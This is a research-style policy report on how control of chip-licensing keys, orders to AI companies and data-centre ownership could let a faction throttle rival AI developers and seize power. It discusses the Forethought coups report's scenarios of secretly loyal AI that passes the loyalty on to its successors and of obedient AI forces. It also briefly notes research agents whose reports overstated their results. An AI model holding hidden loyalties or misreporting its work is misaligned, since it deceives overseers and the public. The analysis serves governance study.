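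Neither estimate is firm. Four companies are a small sample, the headcounts include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to infer many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. The weakest figure is research compute, which they assumed was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Later theoretical work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiments, inference and training as separate places where a shortage of compute could hold research back, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments and training out of its model.

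The second version is also less discouraging for rivals than it looks. A laboratory with restricted compute could train smaller models and still run as many experiments close to the size of its own models as before. But it would be unable to learn how methods behave at the faction's scale, where the scale-dependent gains are.

Rivals could copy some of the leaders' discoveries. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. But the leaders can copy rivals too, and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

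### China under export controls

American export controls are also the closest thing to a test of how developers cope with less compute. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe them as the first of two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022, followed a month later by the release of ChatGPT. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, close to the 6.8 ratio in the two-fleet example. The gap between individual companies is larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

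Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 they have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have recently been closer still. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores that the leading open models had on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, although Amazon owns far more compute than Moonshot.

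These figures measure a slightly different gap from the one the lag formula gives. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking one, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Published gaps are nearly always backward-looking, so predicting them with the formula requires the leader's growth rate instead of the follower's. If the leader's chips grow 2.6-fold a year and its efficiency tenfold, a sevenfold lead amounts to about seven months, which matches the Chinese average. If efficiency only triples each year, the predicted gap is almost a year.

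Chinese companies kept adding chips throughout, so they probably needed little more time than the published gap to reach the American level. But a restricted domestic rival whose fleet had stopped growing would need ten months to catch up when the backward-looking gap was seven, and the difference would widen each year.

Individual models fit the formula less well. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index with an estimated one-eleventh of the training compute. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take about a year. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored slightly lower, so training compute evidently predicts capability only loosely.

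#### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers had more compute than the controls intended. Smuggling supplied perhaps a quarter to a third of China's stock, and the sevenfold ratio already includes this smuggled compute. Adding the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad would lower the ratio to between five and six. A domestic rival with less access to smuggled chips or rented compute would be in a worse position than the Chinese record suggests.

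#### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer skip some of the expensive work. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Distilling the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude.

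Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad capabilities severalfold, but less than tenfold. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one nearly as large as the part of R1 that runs for each token scored 62 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72 per cent for R1 itself. The smallest scored 34 per cent. Distilled models may do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other work.

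If distillation cut the compute Chinese laboratories needed to a third, a sevenfold shortage would have the effect of a 2.3-fold one, and the predicted backward-looking gap would be a little over three months, close to what Raschka measured. The agreement proves little, since the growth rate and the saving are both guesses, but it shows that the recent record can be explained without implausibly fast progress in methods.

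A faction could take away much of this benefit, because distillation needs access to the stronger model. A company allied with the faction could refuse named customers or keep its best model private. Rivals could use false names, or distil from models made by neutral companies and foreign laboratories. If they couldn't distil at all, a sixfold or sevenfold shortage of chips would delay them by the full amount in the table.

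#### Private models and flattering tests

All the published gaps compare released models. Raschka points out that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The true gap to the frontier is therefore three or four months plus however long the leaders hold models back. A faction would have a reason to hold them back longer.

Some tests also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones, whose questions developers can study, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6 to 18 months and calls it remarkable that laboratories with much smaller budgets have kept it so stable.

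The gap is wider in cybersecurity than on the general index. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

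The gap also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important general benchmarks. A faction that acted just after a breakthrough would have a larger-than-average lead.

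Given the Chinese record, a sevenfold shortage of chips is unlikely to leave a capable laboratory years behind. Nobody knows how much the controls slowed Chinese laboratories, which might have been level with the leaders, or ahead, without them. For a restricted American company, a fair estimate is a delay of 8 to 21 months two years after the rules began, and a delay near 8 months would require fast progress in methods.

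### Using a model that somebody else has trained

That delay applies to a company trying to train a leading model. An opposition party or a newspaper could instead download the best open-weight model, so its delay would be the gap between open and closed models plus installation time. Chip rules would hardly change the gap or the installation time, provided the organization had enough old chips to run the model and developers kept releasing good open-weight models.

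Open models are already adequate for many purposes. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are fast and capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Either kind could handle jobs that take a person less than eight hours, but closed models were ahead on jobs of eight to twelve hours. The report explicitly argues for open-source AI, but its estimate agrees with Epoch AI's.

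Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that pattern holds, a small rival using exempt gaming cards would be about a year behind at most.

A six-month-old model can do serious work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Rivals could use the same model to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but it might miss some that a stronger model in the faction's hands would find.

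The supply of open models is less certain than the ability to run them. Most of the best ones come from Chinese companies, and the leading American one is Amazon's Ergo. Meta championed open models in 2024 but later moved away from them, and Alibaba has shown signs of closing its best models. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights this summer but decided against it. A faction could revive the idea and present it as protection against Chinese technology.

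Rivals would keep the model files they already had after a ban on publishing new ones. Pilz and colleagues note that publishing a model's parameters is irreversible. But a rival that could get nothing newer would fall further behind, and a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months after a year. A ban that covered only American publishers would be much weaker, because foreign laboratories would keep releasing models and the files are easy to copy.

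### The number of copies

Even with the same model, the side with more chips could run more copies of it. This matters little for a service that answers occasional questions but more when AI agents do the work, because one organisation can set thousands of them to different parts of a job.

Agents take a lot of compute to run because they read long files and keep track of what they have done. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's recent generation, could produce about 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model on ordinary short requests. On the longest requests, which resemble the work of agents, they could produce 500 million, or 40 times fewer. Across 3.4 million chips, that is roughly 150 tokens a second per chip. If an agent needs at least 35 tokens a second to work at a reasonable speed, one chip can support about four agents.

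Suppose both sides search all the software a state government uses for security holes, the faction to exploit them and the rivals to repair them. Suppose also that they use the same model and the search takes 10 million hours of agents' work. With 100,000 chips, the faction can run 400,000 agents and finish in 25 hours. With 6.8 times fewer chips, the rivals can run about 59,000 agents and need a week. For the six days in between, the faction knows about holes the rivals have not found. The rivals could narrow the gap by searching the most important systems first, but the faction could also start with those systems.

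Rivals would probably be further behind in the number of agents they could run than in H100-equivalents, because old chips fall behind fastest at running agents. If the world's capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year for two years, the faction could run 21 times as many agents as rivals who had started with equal capacity, and the same search would take the rivals about three weeks.

China shows that a laboratory whose models are a few months behind can still be a much smaller presence in the economy. Epoch AI's page on researcher *Anson Ho* lists a finding from October that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Lower prices and a different market explain some of this gap, so it is only a rough sign of how much less work Chinese models do.

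More copies do not always produce proportionally more results. A report by Phil Trammell in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that even millions of automated researchers would be limited by how well people or machines can divide their work and put it back together. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for the same problem in research, where parallel efforts partly duplicate each other, so doubling them less than doubles progress. In the software example, if engineers needed five days to test and install the repairs, however many agents helped find the holes, the rivals would need twelve days in total. Seven times as many agents would cut the search from seven days to one, but the total only to six.

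Efficiency gains would help the rivals in absolute terms, but the ratio between the two sides would stay the same. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* that the efficiency of running models improves 3- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the state government that needed 8,000 H100s to give every employee a full-time agent could do so a year later with 800 to 2,700, using a model of the same quality.

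Having more agents matters most in contests where each side can use almost any number of them, such as finding security holes before an opponent does, or reading and answering everything the opponent publishes. It matters much less where deadlines are long or people set the pace. A law firm with 30 days to reply to a motion gains little from finishing its research in one day instead of seven. A newsroom of 2,000 people with an agent for each would soon run short of editors to check the agents' work, and a faction with seven times as many agents would run even shorter unless it left the work unchecked.

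## Whether a temporary lead could become lasting power

Two years of throttling might leave a rival laboratory 8 to 21 months behind the faction. Its rivals would then catch up unless the faction used that time to change who commands the army, who runs elections or who can overrule it. The most detailed account of how AI might help a small group make such a change is the 2025 report on coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute.

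### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Seizing a country has always taken many people. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains military coups using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them go along with whichever side they expect to win. The plotters capture a radio station, announce that senior generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the rest don't know what their colleagues think. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the limits on his own power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela, and needs officials, judges and voters to tolerate each step.

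Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could reduce the number of people a plotter needs. One is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse illegal orders, but machines that replaced them might not. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state insists during a confrontation with a foreign power that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief. The army deploys them in a hurry, and nobody settles what they should do when his orders conflict with the law.

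AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might train a system that appears to serve its customers but serves him instead. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army might eventually buy one of them for its drones.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest AI. They could use it to break into many military computers at once, design weapons without employees who might talk to the press, or plan a political campaign in far more detail than their opponents could.

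AI labour could help a seizure of power last. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a country needs its workers, and a ruler with enough AI labour might not need them. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it returned power to civilians, and he thinks powerful AI would weaken this kind of pressure.

All this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. The report described such AI in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the day, though AI hacking skills have advanced quickly since then. Davidson expects skill at political strategy to come later than skill at coding or mathematics, because proofs can be checked at once, while the results of a political plan may take years to appear.

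### What throttling would supply

Throttling would mainly help a faction gain exclusive access. Forethought expects fewer organisations to have frontier AI in any case, because training costs are rising and governments may merge private projects into one. Forethought also argues that a front-runner could prolong its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. Denying a competitor licences would have much the same effect as sabotage but would look like regulation.

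Throttling could also make secret loyalties harder to find. Outside auditors may miss a secret loyalty if their own AI is much weaker than the developer's, and the faction might have throttled the auditors if they are universities or competing laboratories. Chip rules would do less to create an obedient AI workforce. Rules that let governed chips run only approved models could force government offices to use the faction's model, but a leader who decides what software the government buys could do that without any chip rules.

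The faction would also need a leading AI model of its own. Company executives have access to their strongest models by default, but a head of state would have to intervene heavily in a laboratory's work to get the same access. Officials who held the signing keys would therefore probably need a laboratory as an ally. The laboratory's executives would know a good deal about the plan and could withdraw, ask for a share of power or try to take all of it.

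The faction would need control of force as well. Davidson said it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone could produce an executive coup. He expects a leader with such access to use it to work out how to get loyal AI into the army. He also thinks a leader who already had loyal AI throughout the army could succeed without exclusive access, because the strategy would be obvious. So the kind of coup he finds most workable doesn't depend on throttling, which would help only with the earlier step of getting loyal AI into the army.

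He allows for one exception. With superintelligent AI and some automated factories, a small group might build enough drones to overthrow a government without using the existing army. In that case a lead in AI could be decisive by itself, but this is the most speculative of his scenarios.

### Objections to the coups report

Filan asked why other people would not use powerful AI to stop a coup. Davidson answered that if the plotters have exclusive access to the most powerful AI, everybody else has weaker AI. If the plotters instead have loyal robots, their opponents may have equally good AI but cannot load it onto machines that the government owns. An opponent's AI would also have no legal authority to act.

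Throttling is more useful against the first kind of resistance than the second, but weaker AI may be good enough for defence. A rival six months behind could find and repair many of the security holes in its own computers. It would be safer if it could use the strongest model before an attacker did. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies that maintain important software early access to its Mythos model for this purpose. A faction that controlled the best model could deny its opponents early access.

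Another objection, from Filan, is that anyone who built a secretly loyal AI would have to wonder whether it had hidden goals of its own, and that even a one-in-twenty chance of this should deter an executive with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company that had judged its system safe enough to sell would have little reason to become much more worried after adding a loyalty. But he agreed that plotters would want to spread their AI through the army faster than other companies did, and that fear of misbehaving AI might hold them back.

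Davidson himself noted that it might be too hard for one company to make sure it could control all of an army's AI systems. The army would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, and military staff who already look for Chinese spies would review the designs. However, the report argues in its discussion of hacking that many of the systems might share the same weaknesses if a single laboratory's AI had designed most of them in a hurry.

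The authors also concede that a leader set on seizing power could remove many of the safeguards they recommend, but argue that one person cannot cancel all of them and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. By the same reasoning, a working system for switching off competitors is dangerous partly because it might tempt someone who would never have built one.

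### A throttling attempt, month by month

Suppose that two years after the rules began, the two equal fleets have each grown to 6.8 million H100-equivalents. The rivals' fleet includes one million older chips that the rules don't cover. The faction then stops renewing its rivals' permissions. The table shows how much of the rivals' fleet would still work if expiry dates were spread evenly and nobody intervened.

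| Time since the first refusal | Three-month permissions | One-week permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.8 million | 6.8 million |
| 1 week | 6.3 million | 1.0 million |
| 1 month | 4.8 million | 1.0 million |
| 2 months | 2.9 million | 1.0 million |
| 3 months | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |

With three-month permissions, the faction would have only 1.4 times as much compute as its rivals after one month and 2.3 times as much after two. The rivals would have trouble with large training runs sooner than these totals suggest, because such runs need thousands of linked chips at once and the rivals would have to keep regrouping the chips that still worked.

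On the first day, the rivals' models would be as good as before. The faction's models would pull ahead only when it finished its next training run, perhaps several months later. In the meantime, the rivals would move their most important work to old chips and to governed chips with late expiry dates.

They would also go to court. An American company can ask a federal judge for an emergency order and may get a hearing within days. Judges generally use such orders to keep things as they are while they hear a case, but the two sides would disagree about what that meant. The company would say its chips should keep working, and the signers would say nobody should make them issue new licences. Delay would also favour the signers, because licences would lapse if they did nothing, whereas police who want to seize a data centre have to act, and a judge can order them to wait.

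The chips' designers could change this. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the signers, or even a single one, extend the current ruleset when the signers cannot agree on a new one. If a court or a state government held a key with this power, and the power also covered licences, the faction could not win by waiting. Aarne and Petrie warn that a signer could abuse the power by agreeing to stricter rules in public and secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. They suggest keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates.

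Legislators would probably act more slowly than judges, and a leader who belonged to the faction could veto their bill. Legislators could still hold hearings or refuse to fund the licensing agency, though defunding it would not force it to issue licenses.

Chip makers could not revive the rivals' chips unless they held keys. They could return to making ungoverned chips if the law allowed it. Aarne and Petrie mention this switch as a way for a state to leave a treaty gradually, which would give other states time to react. Here the delay would hurt the rivals, since new chips take months to pass through a factory. Foreign governments would matter most if they held keys that could renew a licence, because they could use them within hours. Without keys, they could offer only the small amount of compute abroad that the rules don't reach.

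A judge would probably have made a first ruling by the third month. If the faction obeyed a ruling against it, the rivals' chips would start working again within days, and the rivals would have lost a few months. If it refused, it would be openly defying the courts, and the outcome would depend less on AI than on whether police, soldiers and officials followed the faction.

### Slow squeeze or sudden cut

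The faction might avoid refusing renewals outright and instead delay approval of a rival's largest training runs, demand extra safety audits, or set training caps slightly too low for the rival's next model. Existing services would keep running, so customers would notice nothing. Each decision would have a plausible reason, and outsiders would need to compare many of them to see that the faction's friends always got their approvals sooner.

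A squeeze like this could go on for years, but that would also give the rivals time to respond. They could sue, recruit allies, buy old chips and campaign at the next election. Companies that lost contracts because of the delays would have evidence to show a judge.

A sudden cut would suit a faction that needed an advantage for a few days or weeks, perhaps during a disputed election or a declared emergency. The faction would have to prepare, because permissions that expire on different dates cannot all lapse together. It could shorten the renewal interval in advance or make many permissions expire in the same week. Outsiders who could see the expiry dates would have some warning, which is a good reason to publish them.

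#### How fast the faction would have to act

Aarne and Petrie consider a similar problem between states. A state that breaks an agreement gains a decisive advantage only if it can finish some decisive action before others respond. If each state could check the others' chips almost continuously, the action might have to succeed within hours, which they thought implausible in 2025. They expect the violator would have more time under an enforced ruleset, because the other states would know about the violation but their own chips would still obey the agreement until they found a way to remove the restrictions.

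Another concern is that a state could secretly free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign any more updates, which would stop everyone else's chips. A domestic faction that controlled the keys would start in that position. How much time it had would depend on how quickly a court could act and whether officials obeyed, and could be weeks.

Their appendix contains a simple model of when a state would take the risk. If U is how much more the state values winning than keeping the agreement, d is the chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone, and p is its chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first, then breaking it pays when

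U × (1 − d) × p > 1.

The model gives carrying on as before a value of 1. With the example values of U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the state needs a 74 per cent chance of winning. The model can also describe a domestic faction, although a failed coup differs from a lost race between states. A leader who expected to lose the next election might value carrying on at only 0.5, which would lower the required chance to 37 per cent. A sudden cut would therefore be most tempting shortly before the faction expected to lose office.

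#### What the old chips would protect

Ungoverned chips would protect a faction's opponents better against a sudden cutoff than against gradual restrictions. In a crisis lasting a few weeks, an opposition party or newspaper would need only a good model running on a few dozen chips. One that had already installed an open-weight model on its own old machines would be barely affected, but one that rented all its computing from a cloud company, or had never tested a fallback, might lose its tools when it needed them most.

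In this example, a large laboratory would keep about 15 per cent of its raw compute but perhaps only 5 per cent of its capacity to run agents, so it would have to drop most of its customers. That would hurt the laboratory badly, but millions of people would also notice that something had happened, which is a problem for a faction that wants everyone to believe it has already won.

A sudden cut would still be dangerous if the faction combined it with a large hacking campaign, because rivals might need weeks to find security holes that the faction could find in a day.

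If a faction slowly restricted its rivals' access to new chips, the rivals' old chips would protect them less each year as those chips' share of compute shrank. Their main defence would be having time to use courts, elections and the press. Such restrictions would be more worrying if AI progress became so fast that a few months' delay mattered much more than it does now.

### Whether the lead would widen

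Aarne and Petrie warn that a lead in AI can speed up the development of better AI, and that others may find it practically impossible to catch up while this growth continues. The effect depends on whether rivals' AI also speeds up their research.

Suppose each side's research speed depends only on how capable its own AI is. A rival ten months behind would then follow the same path and stay ten months behind. The gap in ability would still widen, because the leader would make more progress in each ten-month period as its AI improved.

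The delay would grow if research speed also depended on chips. Suppose that AI made the faction's research 1.7 times as fast as before, and that throttling deprived the rival of this entire gain. Each year, the faction would make about 20 months of progress at the old speed, while the rival would make 12. The rival would therefore fall about eight months further behind each year.

#### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

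The figure of 1.7 comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR combined the results of many tests, most of which had checkable answers, into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year. The speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At those rates, a ten-month delay used to mean a gap of about 12 points and now means a gap of about 24.

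METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the speed-up, but the published version omits the evidence for this. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed, a figure it called very uncertain. On that estimate, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9-fold gain, which alone would raise the speed to about 1.7 times the baseline.

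*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts on 10 November, relied heavily on this estimate. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change in their forecasts, and even the most bullish forecaster gave only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. They published the November update quickly and said that the modelling might contain errors. The update depends a great deal on one company's results and on a guess about how much of the gain came from AI.

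OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says that people are still central to its research.

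#### Evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best result reached 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. The agents' reports also overstated the results.

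*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with similar results. In each, researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers and one invented technique are a small sample, and newer models have already surpassed those tested. Still, the results agree with OpenAI's figures in that agents do best when they can easily check whether they have succeeded.

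FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that, according to Google DeepMind's safety documents, its Gemini 4 Argon model has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and speeding up AI research. FutureSearch gives about a 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of them by the end of 2027. This forecast is far from the AI Futures Project's, though the two don't flatly contradict each other, since a company might be slow to report a crossing or might trail another laboratory.

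#### What a throttled laboratory would lose

A throttled laboratory could still run AI assistants at today's levels of use. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, enough to rent about 48 H100s for a day at December 2025 prices. A thousand such researchers would need about 48,000 chips, less than 5 per cent of a fleet of a million old chips. The heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day. If all thousand researchers did the same, they would need about 460,000 chips, nearly half of the old fleet, leaving much less for experiments. These figures are rough, because list prices probably exceed what a laboratory pays to run its own models, but old chips are also worse at running agents.

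For now, throttling would probably remove only part of a rival laboratory's speed-up from AI, and each year the laboratory would fall behind by less than eight months of progress at its pre-AI pace. The loss would grow as agents did more of the research, because the laboratory's speed would depend more on how many agents it could run.

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, it will arrive before chip rules can have much effect, since no chip on the market enforces them yet. In that case, a faction could not use the rules to gain a lead, but a laboratory already ahead could use them later to keep others from catching up. It could lobby for them in the name of safety.

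If progress is slower, the rules might cover most chips while AI takes over more and more of the research. Gradually cutting rivals' computing power would then do the most damage, because they would lose both experiments and research agents, and each month of delay would set them back more than the last. The faction would still have to use its better AI to gain control of the army or the state before the next election or court ruling took away its control of the keys.

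## How chip control compares with other routes to concentrated power

A faction could use AI to gain power without controlling the chip rules. It could give orders to AI companies, take over a leading laboratory, own the data centres its rivals rent, or automate the army. Power might also become concentrated without anybody planning it. Some of these routes are already open, so the danger of chip control depends on how much power it would add to what they already offer.

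| Route | Who could use it | Whose cooperation it needs | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility | Would ungoverned chips protect rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling through chip rules | Whoever directs enough signers | A few signers | Up to three months with three-month permissions | Owners know at once | Days, once renewals resume | Small rivals yes, large ones partly |
| Orders to AI companies | A president and a few officials | The target company must obey | Hours | Customers notice a withdrawal, but conditions can stay secret | Days or weeks | Partly, if rivals have open-weight models |
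| Control of a leading laboratory | Its chief executive or a few insiders | Some engineers and security staff | Months | Possibly none | Hard, if hidden loyalties spread to later models | Little |
| Ownership of data centres | A cloud company's owner | A few executives | About 90 days under one large contract | The tenant knows | As fast as the tenant finds other chips | Only if rivals own the chips |
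| Automated security forces | A head of state or senior commanders | Fewer people as machines replace soldiers | Years to build, days to use | Purchases show, loyalties may not | Very hard | No |
| Gradual concentration | Companies and officials with the most AI | Nobody has to agree to a plan | Years | Low | Hard | A little |

The speeds for government orders and data-centre contracts come from events in 2026. The other entries are mostly judgements.

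### Orders to AI companies

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer.

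The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Citing Politico, Bove (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and Anthropic restored both models to their usual customers on 1 July.

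Anthropic first had to make promises, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed in a letter, according to the German broadcaster DW. The company would look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed.

The June letter took Anthropic's best products off the market in a day, and the whole episode was over within three weeks. Throttling would have been much slower. With three-month permissions, a chip authority would have stopped only a third of Anthropic's chips after a month. But the letter did not reduce the company's compute. Anthropic lost customers and revenue, but it could still sell its older models and train new ones.

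An order also works only if its target obeys. Anthropic complied while publicly disagreeing, and most companies with offices and executives in the United States would also comply, because breaking export law can bring criminal penalties. The clearest thing chip rules would add to American officials' existing powers is probably the ability to stop a chip by not renewing its licence, whether or not its owner obeys.

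#### From voluntary testing to licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. As J. Benton Heath describes the order in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers then give the government access 30 days before they release those models to "trusted partners". The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access can last, so Heath thinks a model could in principle stay available only to those partners indefinitely.

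Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. CNBC cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, but a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

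Adam Conner argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. The Center regularly criticizes the administration, but a think tank on the right had already described the system in similar terms. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." The rules were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the rules covered.

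Conner describes two hypothetical abuses. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. In either case, a faction would have the exclusive access to strong AI that makes throttling dangerous, even if no chips had guarantee processors.

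None of this proves that a faction has captured anything. Conner accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were more annoyed with the company than worried about the model, after a long dispute over military uses of its AI. The government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which account was right, and the same secrecy would hide the motives of a faction using this power.

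The route has legal limits. Heath expects courts to quickly block a compulsory permit system with no statute behind it, which is why the executive order relies on voluntary cooperation. Orders to companies also do little about models that anybody can download. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right points. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left Washington only a narrow path to regulating such models. A newspaper that ran an open-weight model on its own old machines would therefore be fairly safe from government orders and throttling, while a company that sells its own closed models would be exposed to both.

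### Renting from a competitor

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the companies that own it already have some power to restrict them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. The owner, SpaceX, also runs the laboratory that develops the Grok models. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 1 has about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using five months earlier.

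When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it described its Colossus lease to Anthropic as costing $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side able to leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). A week later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the deal a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day notice period, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out, but The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* also quotes him as saying that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point".

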